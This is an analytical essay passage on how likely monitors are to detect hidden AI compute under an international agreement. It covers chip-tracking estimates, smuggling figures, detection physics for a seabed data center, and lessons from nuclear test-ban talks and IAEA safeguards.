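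Combining several methods doesn't necessarily help. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, which is reasonable for ordinary buildings. If each method misses 20% of sites, together they miss only 4%. But a state that builds inside a mountain and runs its own generator defeats both, so the pair might miss nearly as many concealed sites as either one alone. Vibration sensors can pick up underground machinery, but only from nearby, and damping may defeat them. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little if the owner disconnects the training network from the outside world.

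### Counting chips instead of buildings

Even if searchers can't be sure of finding the building, they can at least try to estimate how many chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* is a public catalogue of the world's largest AI data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million chips (78%) to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

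These are probably H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3% of the global stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* also quotes Epoch AI describing the 15% as a share of the AI compute delivered by November 2025.

The 15% comes from a search for only the largest sites, so it is not a detection probability. Epoch AI's small team, working from public sources, could hardly have covered the rest. Most of the other 85% is presumably in data centers whose owners would declare them if a treaty required it. A government would learn more from the chips still unaccounted for after everyone has made a declaration.

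Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this remainder could be about a million chips, because they expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million as well. They treat the million as a rough limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. The limit is useful because it holds however well the owner hides the building, but it is very high. A million H100s at 40% of peak speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes and 10^27 in 29 days.

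Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is, either. Epoch AI cites press reports about a cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. An investigator would have known who owned the other 50,000 but not where they were.

Smuggling is a rare case in which people have tried to hide AI chips from a government. Epoch AI added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then estimated how many more had gone unnoticed. Combining the result with a separate estimate, based on the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each one sold, gave a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

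To do this, Epoch AI needed a detection probability, so it assumed that authorities and journalists had detected about 25% of the diverted compute, with a 90% interval from 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%). Since nobody has measured this rate for chips, Epoch AI based its assumption on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. With the same evidence, a rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%.

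A treaty drafter could not simply reuse Epoch AI's 25% detection rate, which describes what prosecutors and reporters eventually learned about commercial smugglers, often long after the chips had moved. Epoch AI chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments, but learning about those shipments later would do little to help a government stop a training run. Sellers could also advertise to customers inside China, where selling the chips is legal, while a state project would have no reason to advertise.

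Two alleged schemes account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Most smuggling may happen on this scale, or large schemes may attract attention while many small ones go unnoticed. The second possibility fits reports of sellers who handled dozens of chips a month or orders of 200 to 300. If an agreement is meant to guard against one large hidden cluster, it matters a great deal whether the missing chips are in one building or in a thousand offices.

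### An underwater site in four places

The seabed study shows how much the probability of detection can change when the only thing that varies is how careful the cheater is. Teague and colleagues describe a cluster of 75 to 100 sealed pods that draws 150 to 200 megawatts and covers between 1.7 and 9 hectares. They write that whether this is a viable way to evade a treaty depends on the probability of detection, but they give no figure. Their appendix contains enough information to calculate a rough probability of detection by thermal satellites.

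The pods warm the water flowing past them. The rise in surface temperature is roughly

heat released / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth over which the heat mixes)

Releasing 200 megawatts of heat into a current of 0.17 metres per second, across a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres, would warm the water by 0.3°C. Teague and colleagues compare that with natural variation in sea temperature, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. If the variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, and the verifier raises an alarm at 0.6°C above normal, then 2.3% of clear images of water with no data center would set off the alarm.

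| Where the state puts the pods | Temperature rise | Chance of an alarm per clear image |
|---|---|---|
| Still lake in summer, heat trapped in the top 10 m | 2.4°C | Over 99.9% |
| Still lake, heat mixed through 35 m | 0.68°C | 60% |
| Coast with a current of 0.17 m/s | 0.3°C | 16% |
| Coast with a current of 0.5 m/s | 0.1°C | 5% |

The lake rows use Teague and colleagues' assumptions of 150 megawatts and a width of 300 metres, which favour the cheat, so the real contrast would be larger. The percentages are also crude. A verifier could improve detection by comparing a patch of water with its surroundings or averaging many images, while cloud and coarse resolution would make it harder. But the probability of detection ranges from near certainty to barely more than the false alarm rate depending only on where a competent engineer lowers the pods.

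Detection also depends on when the verifier starts looking. Teague and colleagues think satellites would be far more likely to catch the project during construction. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables. Perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs, and most carry transponders that make them easy to follow. A state that finished laying its cable before the agreement began would avoid this risk.

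The state would still have to repair the machines. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many interruptions don't require anyone to touch the hardware, but some do, and every repair ship would be visible from orbit. The state could make fewer visits by installing a lot of spare equipment, so the chance of catching it also depends on its budget.

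The detection probability also depends on the verifier's legal rights. A floating microphone could pick up the hum of the site's transformers from roughly 5 to 20 kilometres away, so it would usually have to be inside the suspected state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from shore. Wind farms, pumping stations and ships' generators hum at the same frequency, so someone would then have to send an underwater vehicle to look. Teague and colleagues suggest that an agreement could expressly allow such surveys, which would change the detection probability considerably.

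They judge underwater sites much less likely than data centers in mines or ordinary industrial buildings, which are easier to repair and attract less attention during construction. A rational cheat would probably choose one of those, but nobody has published an equally detailed analysis of either.

### Why few authors name several adversaries

Authors could still publish detection probabilities without an agreed threat model. They could give one probability for a company that runs a large site openly and another for a state that disguises ten medium-sized ones, and let governments decide which case concerns them more. The AI Futures Project did something like this for a single adversary, a competent Chinese effort that starts a year before the deal. For declared sites, Rahman and Tajdari published separate detection rates for 20 families of disguise without waiting for agreement on which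 one a cheat would use.

Koopmanschap and Barten come closest for hidden sites. They rate search methods at four sizes of facility, with and without concealment, but with symbols instead of percentages. Part of the reason is surely a lack of evidence. They write that the smallest detectable site depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining all their methods, which is hard to estimate from public information. An agency that knew the answer would have good reason to keep it secret, because a table of detection rates would show a cheat where to hide. Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty with undeclared facilities.

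Habits from computer security probably play a part too. Security researchers plan for the strongest plausible opponent because a system that stops the strongest will stop everyone else. Harack and colleagues likewise make deliberately pessimistic assumptions and argue that mechanisms that work under them should also work in easier conditions. This approach suits declared sites, where inspectors can keep adding safeguards to chips they already control. With hidden sites, the strongest opponent might escape detection altogether, in which case a worst-case analysis gives a detection probability close to zero and leaves out the many weaker opponents that a search would catch.

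Authors also don't know which violations are worth catching. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls its own threat model "under-developed" and asks readers what scale of covert evasion would be consequential, and whether a cheat would need several secret training runs to defeat a slowdown. The draft relies on the concept of a covert adversary from cryptography, who cheats only if the expected gain exceeds the probability of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. To derive a required detection probability from this, someone has to estimate the gain, which depends on how much a hidden cluster of a given size could accomplish.

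Proposals may also avoid naming a potential violator for diplomatic reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and a draft that listed the odds of catching each of them would be awkward to show to either. Teague and colleagues refer only to a well-resourced state. Without a named country, an analyst has no specific coastline, shipyards or power grid on which to base an estimate.

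Only the shortage of evidence is a serious obstacle, and governments could reduce it. One agency could disguise a set of buildings and ask another to find them, without telling it how many there were or where. The buildings would not need AI chips, because industrial heaters would produce the same kinds of heat and electricity signals for satellites and power records to pick up, and would cost much less. If the searchers found all of 29 such sites, that would support a claim of 90% detection for that disguise at that size. The exercise would not measure detection through whistleblowers or spies, because no one would have a reason to risk prison by reporting a site that contained only heaters.

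## Third explanation: the number is left for negotiators

A researcher with good measurements and a clear idea of who might cheat would still have to decide whether 90% detection is enough. People who leave that decision to negotiators may be making either of two claims. The weak claim is that acceptable risk is a political choice, so researchers are right not to state a number. The strong claim is that proposals are deliberately vague because vagueness helps the parties agree or keeps their options open. The weak claim could hold for every proposal even if nobody had ever withheld a number for tactical reasons.

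The weak claim can excuse a missing target, but not a missing performance figure. Only engineers can find out how much an instrument delivers.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the history of nuclear arms control to explain why engineers can't supply the target. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare and monitor every training run above a set amount of compute. Its drafters would have to settle how large an undeclared run the monitoring must detect, with what probability and how quickly. Detection limits, false alarm rates and the cost of evasion narrow the range of sensible answers, but governments must choose within that range. Daley proposes no figures for any of these questions.

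### Three inspections or seven

Daley's main example is a dispute from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven.

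*The politics of verification*, which Krass wrote in 1985 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces how the two sides reached those numbers. US negotiators first wanted to be able to inspect every unidentified tremor, then a small fraction of them, then 20 a year. Under President Kennedy they asked for between 10 and 20, then eight, then seven, with an undisclosed fallback of six. The Soviet Union moved from zero to three. In the early rounds, the United States insisted that the right number was a technical question, while the Soviet Union called it a political one.

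The Soviet description seems more accurate, since a number with a secret fallback is a bargaining position. Neither side's number implies a particular detection probability. Suppose there are 100 unidentified tremors a year, some of them secret tests, and inspectors pick sites at random and always recognise a test.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
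|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |

Real inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious sites first. Better seismographs would also help. If they reduced the unidentified tremors to 30, three inspections would catch at least one of five tests 43% of the time, more often than seven inspections would among 100 tremors. The Soviet Union suggested placing unmanned seismic stations on the parties' territory, but the United States did not accept this.

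A growing number of US experts thought that three inspections would be enough to deter cheating, but the two governments still failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. The gap between three and seven inspections was only part of the reason. Daley notes that the governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and SIPRI warns that they were much further apart than one would think from the numbers.

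Scientists had meanwhile found a way to cheat. A state could explode a bomb in a large underground cavity, which would weaken the seismic signal. Corden's account of the test ban's verification dates the idea to 1959. Nobody knew how practical it was. According to Daley, opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters emphasised the difficulty of carrying out such a test and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science didn't determine how much risk to accept.

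Daley takes this lesson from Gallagher, who studied US test ban policy from Eisenhower to Clinton and found that the assumptions about verification behind it shaped domestic debates in ways that hindered stable agreement. In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) reached a similar conclusion about talks between 1982 and 1990 on two treaties that limited nuclear explosions. They found that people can misuse technical arguments to promote a political agenda, though the talks also produced new verification procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance.

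### "Adequate" and "effective"

For later treaties, US officials described the required standard of verification with an adjective. President Nixon used "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the US delegation at SALT, the talks on limiting strategic nuclear weapons. In 1977 Congress amended the law on the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to require "adequate verification" of arms control agreements. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate considered "adequate" less ambiguous.

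According to SIPRI, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations considered verification adequate if US intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, or affected the strategic balance, in time for an effective response. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, argued that violations small enough to hide would not matter militarily, and that the United States would notice larger ones in time.

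The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also listed four things to consider when judging adequacy: how hostile the parties were, how much risk a violation would pose, how easily the United States could respond, and what it would gain politically from the treaty. None of these is a property of the monitoring equipment, so the same satellites could be adequate for a treaty with a friendly state but not for one with an enemy.

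The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes the new test as stricter, with an emphasis on on-site inspection. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first head of the arms control agency, also wanted to limit the number of ambiguous situations. SIPRI thought the new word did little more than signal the administration's break with its predecessors.

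The later official definition supports SIPRI's view. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, quotes Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. Nitze considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. "Adequate" had meant almost exactly the same thing under Carter. Secretary of State James Baker later added that the United States should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. Ford says the combined version seems to be the closest anyone has come to offering an official test.

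These definitions cover two parts of a complete detection target, the size of the violation and the time allowed for detecting it, but give no figure for either. The violation must be "militarily significant", and it must be detected early enough to allow a response. The definitions include no detection probability or false alarm rate. Taken literally, they require certain detection, although The Foreign Service Journal (2009) observes that no agreement is 100% verifiable.

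Ford also shows why officials might prefer the phrase "militarily significant" to a number. If China had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, secretly gathering material for another 30 would not entirely upset the balance, but material for one or two would matter a great deal in a country that had none. The phrase covers both cases, while a treaty with a number might need a different one for each party. Compute agreements might pose the same problem for governments, since a hidden cluster could matter more in a country with advanced AI companies than in one without them.

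### What monitoring reveals besides cheating

Monitoring that detects more also tends to expose more secrets, which limits how much of it a state will accept. This makes choosing a detection probability harder than it would be if governments could get more detection just by paying for it.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might secretly arm and a rival that monitors it. An agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect arming that the first state prefers to comply, and it must not reveal so much that the rival would rather exploit the information by attacking or building up its own forces. Leaving out a discount for delay, they write the first requirement as

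(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the agreement creates for the two states, G is what the first state would gain by arming successfully, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected loss from ending the agreement, which happens if the attempt succeeds and becomes known, or fails and is detected.

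Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10 and k is 1. Monitoring then needs a detection probability of at least 33% if G is 50, and at least 67% if G is 80. If monitoring with a detection probability above 50% would reveal too many military secrets, the two states can make an agreement when G is 50 but not when G is 80, however good their instruments are.

The model makes detection probability the central quantity in arms control, unlike most AI proposals. But it assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. In practice, an honest state would sometimes be punished by mistake, which would make the agreement worth less to it.

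The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles illustrate the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would learn too much. In the second round, it proposed inspecting only one missile factory, with a sensor that would recognise banned missiles without revealing the technical details of the others. The two sides reached agreement even though US officials understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

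Daley expects a similar problem with compute. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of how heavily the chips were used. The same data could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its compute and which data centers are used for national security work. A rival could also store the data and analyse it again years later, when better AI would extract more from it.

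Daley argues that these difficulties make each other worse. A state that fears exposure restricts the data it provides, so the other side is less certain that the state is complying. Domestic opponents use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive access, which makes the first state more afraid. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

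### What a published number would give away

A published detection probability could show a cheat what is likely to get through. General David Jones, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that people had discussed verification too much in public and that continuing might endanger intelligence systems. The risk depends on the method. Shavit's 90% relies on picking chips at random, so a cheat who knows the figure still can't tell which chips are safe to use. A list of detection rates for different disguises would help a cheat more, because it would show which disguise works best.

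Daley proposes keeping sensitive methods secret while publishing the test results. Tests would use threat models that the parties had agreed on in advance, and testers would disclose their funding, have others replicate their results, and give confidence intervals. For the most sensitive tests, a panel with security clearances or the trust of both sides would release only its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. For example, it might announce that monitoring would have a 70% to 90% chance of detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP within a week. That would tell a legislature a lot without revealing much to a cheat. Daley concedes that none of this would work if the parties didn't trust the panel.

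Defending a number can also embarrass a government. SIPRI describes a proposal from the 1980s or earlier to ban the production of nuclear explosive material. Its supporters considered the ban adequately verifiable if monitoring had a reasonable probability of detecting secret production equal to 10% of the US stockpile over ten years. By SIPRI's estimate, 1% of the stockpile each year was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown thought that a president who called this adequate would quite likely end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

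Critics could likewise make compute figures sound worse by restating them. The AI Futures Project's low estimate of what China could divert is 0.1% of the world's AI compute, which sounds negligible, but critics could describe it as 200,000 of the most sought-after chips in the world. They could also describe a 90% detection probability as a 10% chance of missing a violation.

But adjectives did not protect governments from such attacks. One senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and suggested that Mrs Brown would be suspicious of a husband who called himself adequately faithful. Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. The next administration dropped the word within a few years. Governments have also demanded strict verification for tactical reasons. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator at the first SALT talks, wrote that Nixon told the delegation to demand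 on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads, and that Nixon must have known the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept.

Whether a number would have worked better depends on the critics, whom SIPRI divides into three groups. The "substantive" school cares about violations that would change the military balance, so a detection probability for violations of that size would answer its main question. The "legalistic" school cares about every violation, and SIPRI points out that monitoring for very small ones inevitably raises the false alarm rate. The "metaphysical" school wants proof that nobody is cheating. No detection probability below 100% could satisfy its members, and even 100% might not, since they could doubt the calculation.

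Disclosure has had mixed results. In 1978 President Carter officially admitted that US satellites photographed the Soviet Union, and his administration released a summary of the compliance questions the two sides had discussed under SALT. The Soviet Union objected only mildly, but American opponents of the agreements continued to suspect that the government was withholding worse evidence. SIPRI nevertheless favours releasing more information, because excessive secrecy had damaged public confidence.

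The other danger is that a published number could lead to demands for more access. If a power meter detects 60% of forbidden runs and a legislature wants 90%, its members may ask inspectors to read the operator's code as well. A number could also stop such demands, because a government has a good reason to refuse further access if the meter already meets the agreed target. Daley wants new demands for access to rest on tested evidence, and he wants monitoring systems to separate the answer about compliance from everything else they could reveal. He doesn't know whether anyone can build such a system for compute that would withstand a hostile state.

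Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics less weight than Gallagher does. They think hawks block agreements because the access that would satisfy hawks usually exposes so much that the other side refuses it. If Coe and Vaynman are right, publishing a detection probability should do little harm where instruments reveal few secrets. SIPRI's metaphysical school is a problem for this theory, because no amount of access would satisfy its members.

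On balance, Daley's proposal seems better than giving no number, at least for declared sites. Opponents can exploit a verbal description as easily as a number, and a verbal description gives supporters nothing definite to defend. The case for secrecy is stronger for hidden sites, because publishing a detection rate would partly reveal what intelligence agencies can see.

### Whether anyone has held a number back

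Governments have been deliberately vague in other negotiations. The 1972 treaty on missile defences relied on "national technical means" of verification, a phrase that covered reconnaissance satellites without mentioning them. In 1978, Carter admitted that the United States used these satellites to photograph the Soviet Union. SIPRI lists four other US-Soviet agreements that used the same phrase. In the SALT talks, Soviet negotiators at first refused to discuss numbers of missiles until the two sides had agreed on principles.

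Such vagueness doesn't always help. SIPRI found that abstract statements about verification allowed either friendly agreement or violent dispute between the two superpowers, and that their negotiations produced both.

There is no comparable evidence for AI compute. No one proposing a verification scheme is known to have written that they withheld a detection probability to help negotiators. Baker and colleagues come closest, suggesting that policymakers later replace "thousands" of chips with an exact threshold. Their suggestion supports the weak claim, but it concerns the size of a violation rather than the chance of detecting it.

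The lack of an admission proves little, since someone who withholds a number for tactical reasons has no reason to say so. Published work is better evidence. The draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* asks readers how much covert evasion would matter, which would be odd if its writers wanted to keep the answer vague. Shavit published a detection probability in 2023, and the researchers who tested monitors in 2026 published their error rates, including unflattering ones.

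Most authors also have little to gain from diplomatic ambiguity. They are researchers who don't represent any government, so a number in their papers commits nobody, and it couldn't disrupt negotiations over a treaty on AI compute because none are under way.

Writers might also omit numbers to make a proposal more persuasive. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* says inspectors could make it "extremely difficult" to carry out unapproved training runs without being noticed. A reader may find that more reassuring than an 87% chance of detection within a day, even if both describe the same system. This motive is plausible for advocates, but there is no direct evidence for it either.

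Work aimed at governments fits the weak claim better. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, writes that parties to an agreement would need "high confidence" that the other side has no large unreported data centers, but it gives no percentage. IFP recommends a government-industry consortium to define clear verification goals, partly because the US government can say which targets an international agreement would need. It also proposes a contest in which teams win prizes for breaking mock agreements without getting caught. If enough teams took part, the results would provide detection rates.

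*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, likewise treats precision as an advantage. It argues that governments could set clear benchmarks for verification because compute is measurable.

The United States and China are the two governments that matter most, but no known official statement from either in 2026 sets a standard for verifying limits on AI compute, whether in numbers or in words such as "adequate". In September 2026, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the purpose of the dialogue as exchanging views on risks and benefits, with another round due by November. They do not mention verification, and neither does *Urgent* (2026), a report by China's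 state news agency, Xinhua.

The strong claim could still become true once governments start to negotiate. The clearest sign would be officials using words such as "effective" in public while their agencies work with percentages in private.

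## How the nuclear inspection system came to state its numbers

Governments gave the IAEA an obligation worded in adjectives such as "timely" and "significant", and it had to turn those words into figures that inspectors could plan with. Most proposals for verifying compute agreements leave out this step. The IAEA's publications and some declassified US papers are enough to work out whether the treaty, the measurements or the threat model came first.

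### From treaty text to numbers

IAEA inspectors were at work long before they had a numerical target. Their first inspection under the agency's own rules was in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone et al., 2019) recounts how a committee open to every IAEA member state negotiated a model agreement between April 1970 and March 1971, working from a complete IAEA draft. The agreed text, INFCIRC/153, called for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material but gave no figures for either term.

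In 1975 the IAEA's director general appointed a Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), initially ten experts who were nominated by governments but served as individuals. Carlson, who chaired the group from 2001 to 2006, writes in *SAGSI* that one of its first tasks was to interpret these terms. The group submitted its estimates in 1977, about two years after it was formed, though Cochran writes that it considered the problem for several years. *Studies of Technical Criteria for the Application of IAEA Safeguards* (Shea, Tolchenkov and Hough, 1978) describes a system of criteria for clarifying the objective, which IAEA staff were still developing.

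Negotiators therefore agreed on a text in less than a year, and specialists supplied the numbers about six years later. That fits the idea that leaving numbers out makes agreement easier, but none of these accounts mentions anyone leaving them out for that reason. The negotiators of 1970 also left technical advisers to decide how much risk was acceptable, whereas researchers now say that negotiators should decide this for compute agreements.

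### What the numbers rested on

Carlson notes that the IAEA has long kept SAGSI's reports from its member states, so the group's reasoning is hard to reconstruct. The origin of the quantities is clearest, because the IAEA cited a United Nations report from October 1967, before the treaty existed, for the amount of material needed to make a bomb. On SAGSI's advice, the IAEA set each detection time within a factor of three of the conversion time, the time a state would need to make bomb parts.

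The detection probability and false alarm rate had no comparable basis. The best evidence of how officials chose such figures is a memo by Shea and Smith (1978), two officials of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*. During 1977 an informal group from several US agencies worked out criteria to help the American member of SAGSI. The State Department sent the resulting position to its embassies on 23 October, too late for the September SAGSI meeting where officials had wanted to use it. The position was that safeguards should have a 95% to 99% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within a year, with a false alarm probability of 1% to 5%. For low-enriched uranium, a 90% chance of detection would be enough.

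Shea and Smith report that these criteria came mainly from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Nobody had derived them from a formal study or rigorously checked that they were consistent with one another. The US government regarded them as desirable goals that the IAEA could not yet meet. In its cable, the State Department argued against lowering the goals to match existing capabilities, because the shortfall would show how much more money and research the inspectors needed.

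The commission's staff had serious doubts. They thought a goal should be achievable by foreseeable means within a reasonable time, and that impractical goals could turn people against setting goals at all. Some combinations of detection probability and false alarm rate might be virtually impossible to achieve, so they wanted an analysis of the measurements each combination would require. They also worried that stating a quantity would make smaller thefts look acceptable.

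These papers show how one government chose its figures, and SAGSI may have been more careful. But the IAEA adopted similar, slightly less demanding figures of 90% to 95% detection with less than 5% false alarms.

Some of the detailed work on costs came four years after SAGSI had submitted its estimates. In *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria*, Mullen and Reardon (1981) used a model of inspections at plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel, and varied seven factors to see how the inspectors' workload changed. The plant's throughput, the quantity to be detected and the required detection probability had the greatest effect on cost. Among other things, they wanted to be able to calculate how much more inspection it would take to go from 90% detection to 99%, which a government would want to know before choosing between the two.

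Under the standard applied to nuclear inspections in 1977, researchers could now propose a target detection probability for compute agreements, since they have measured detection rates for individual chips and a formula for sampling the chips.

### Goals that large plants could not meet

The IAEA used its numbers as guidelines, never as requirements. It derived a separate inspection goal from them for each plant, taking into account how accurately inspectors could measure the material and what they could reasonably ask of the operator. Some goals were stricter than the guideline. At a typical research reactor, inspectors aimed to notice a single missing fuel assembly, which holds at most 400 grams of highly enriched uranium, although the guideline quantity was 25 kg. At a few plants that handled low-enriched uranium in bulk, the goal was as loose as five significant quantities.

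Full inventories are also slow, because an operator has to stop production and clean out the equipment. This often takes longer than the seven to ten days a state would need to make bomb parts from plutonium metal. The IAEA concluded that four full inventories a year were the practical maximum, and most operators were reluctant to do more than one or two. Inspectors tried to fill the gaps with cameras, seals and partial inventories, and stayed permanently at some larger plants. Cochran says tight resources and resistance from member states still kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

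Plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel caused the most trouble. The IAEA put the uncertainty of its measurements at about 1% of the material. This error grows with the amount that passes through the plant, but the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, explain that the IAEA acknowledged it could not meet the original goal and adopted a relaxed one. It relied on a quantity called E, the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to detect with 95% probability and 5% false alarms. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

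E = (1.645 + 1.645) × σ

For a plant that processes 800 tonnes of fuel a year, Kuperman and colleagues give E as 246 kg of plutonium, enough for about 30 bombs. This implies a standard deviation of about 75 kg. The table scales the same error to smaller plants that take one inventory a year.

| Fuel processed per year | Smallest loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
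|---|---|---|
| 25 tonnes | 8 kg | 96% |
| 100 tonnes | 31 kg | 22% |
| 800 tonnes | 246 kg | 6% |

At the largest plant, the chance of an alarm after the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium is 6%, compared with 5% when nothing is missing. The US commission's staff had warned in 1978 that the plutonium goal might be impossible to meet in any country with a plant that processed 100 tonnes or more a year.

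Taking inventories more often would help. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden removal of one significant quantity. By the table's arithmetic, E for a week's throughput at the 800-tonne plant is about 5 kg. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so inspectors would have to estimate the material inside running equipment. Weekly tests with a 5% false alarm rate would also have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm a year at a plant with no diversion. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators may ignore frequent false alarms or switch the system off.

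Critics saw the relaxed goal as lowering the standard until existing safeguards could meet it. NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts that Miller had argued it was reasonable to judge safeguards' effectiveness by the detection goals, partly for the sake of the system's credibility. Cochran also objected to the one-month time goal, because US scientists had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, and even a month would be too short for diplomacy to stop a state.

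In 1983 the IAEA answered that it would be unreasonable to set a target nobody could achieve. Most of the large plants handling bomb-usable material were then in countries that already had nuclear weapons, and none was under safeguards. At all but one of the smaller plants it inspected, accounting could still detect the loss of one significant quantity, sometimes with difficulty. A state that stole low-enriched uranium would have to process it further, which would give inspectors another chance to notice. The IAEA also considered whether a state might take a little from each of many plants. It judged that this would not appeal to a state, because so many people would have to take part, and that guarding against it would require inspections too intrusive for governments to accept.

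This is a reasonable defence of the inspectors, but a government that read "90 to 95%" and knew nothing about plant size would still have badly overestimated its protection. Yet critics could demonstrate the shortfall only because the IAEA had published a numerical goal. If it had promised "high confidence", nobody could have shown that an 800-tonne plant fell short by a factor of 30.

An inspection agency can keep publishing its goals after it stops reporting whether it met them. The IAEA used to state in its annual safeguards report how far it had met its inspection goals, but FDD (2017), an American think tank, found no such information in the report for 2015. According to Heinonen (2017), the IAEA gave more weight to the quantity goal than to the timeliness goal when it evaluated its performance. A compute agreement might need to give timeliness more weight, because a large site can finish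 a forbidden training run in days.

Specialists are still checking the detection probabilities for declared material. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) describes a simulation of inspections in which up to two significant quantities are missing. For part of the work, the researchers removed plates from real fuel elements, as a violator might, and measured what remained. Their results suggest that measurements meant to detect partly emptied items behave in more complicated ways than the standard assumptions allow.

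### When the material was not on the list

In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme, even though it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Better accounting at Iraq's declared sites would not have revealed the programme. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, explain that earlier inspections had missed it because the IAEA had no procedures for finding a programme without obvious links to declared sites.

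The IAEA then had to judge whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. From 1997 states could sign an additional protocol that gave inspectors more information and access to places beyond the declared sites. The old targets did not suit this work. Carlson and colleagues point out that the significant quantity doesn't apply, because a state breaks its agreement by using even a small amount of undeclared material. In his earlier article on SAGSI, Carlson writes that a conclusion that a state has no hidden activities can never be as definitive as one about a declared inventory. It depends on expert judgement, and other states have to trust the experts.

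In 2012 several states objected that the IAEA's new approach, which plans inspections around each state's circumstances, could produce subjective and politically motivated conclusions. The dispute lasted two years. The approach had other problems, including that the IAEA's board had not formally approved it, but the dispute suggests that leaving numbers out of a verdict may not make it less controversial.

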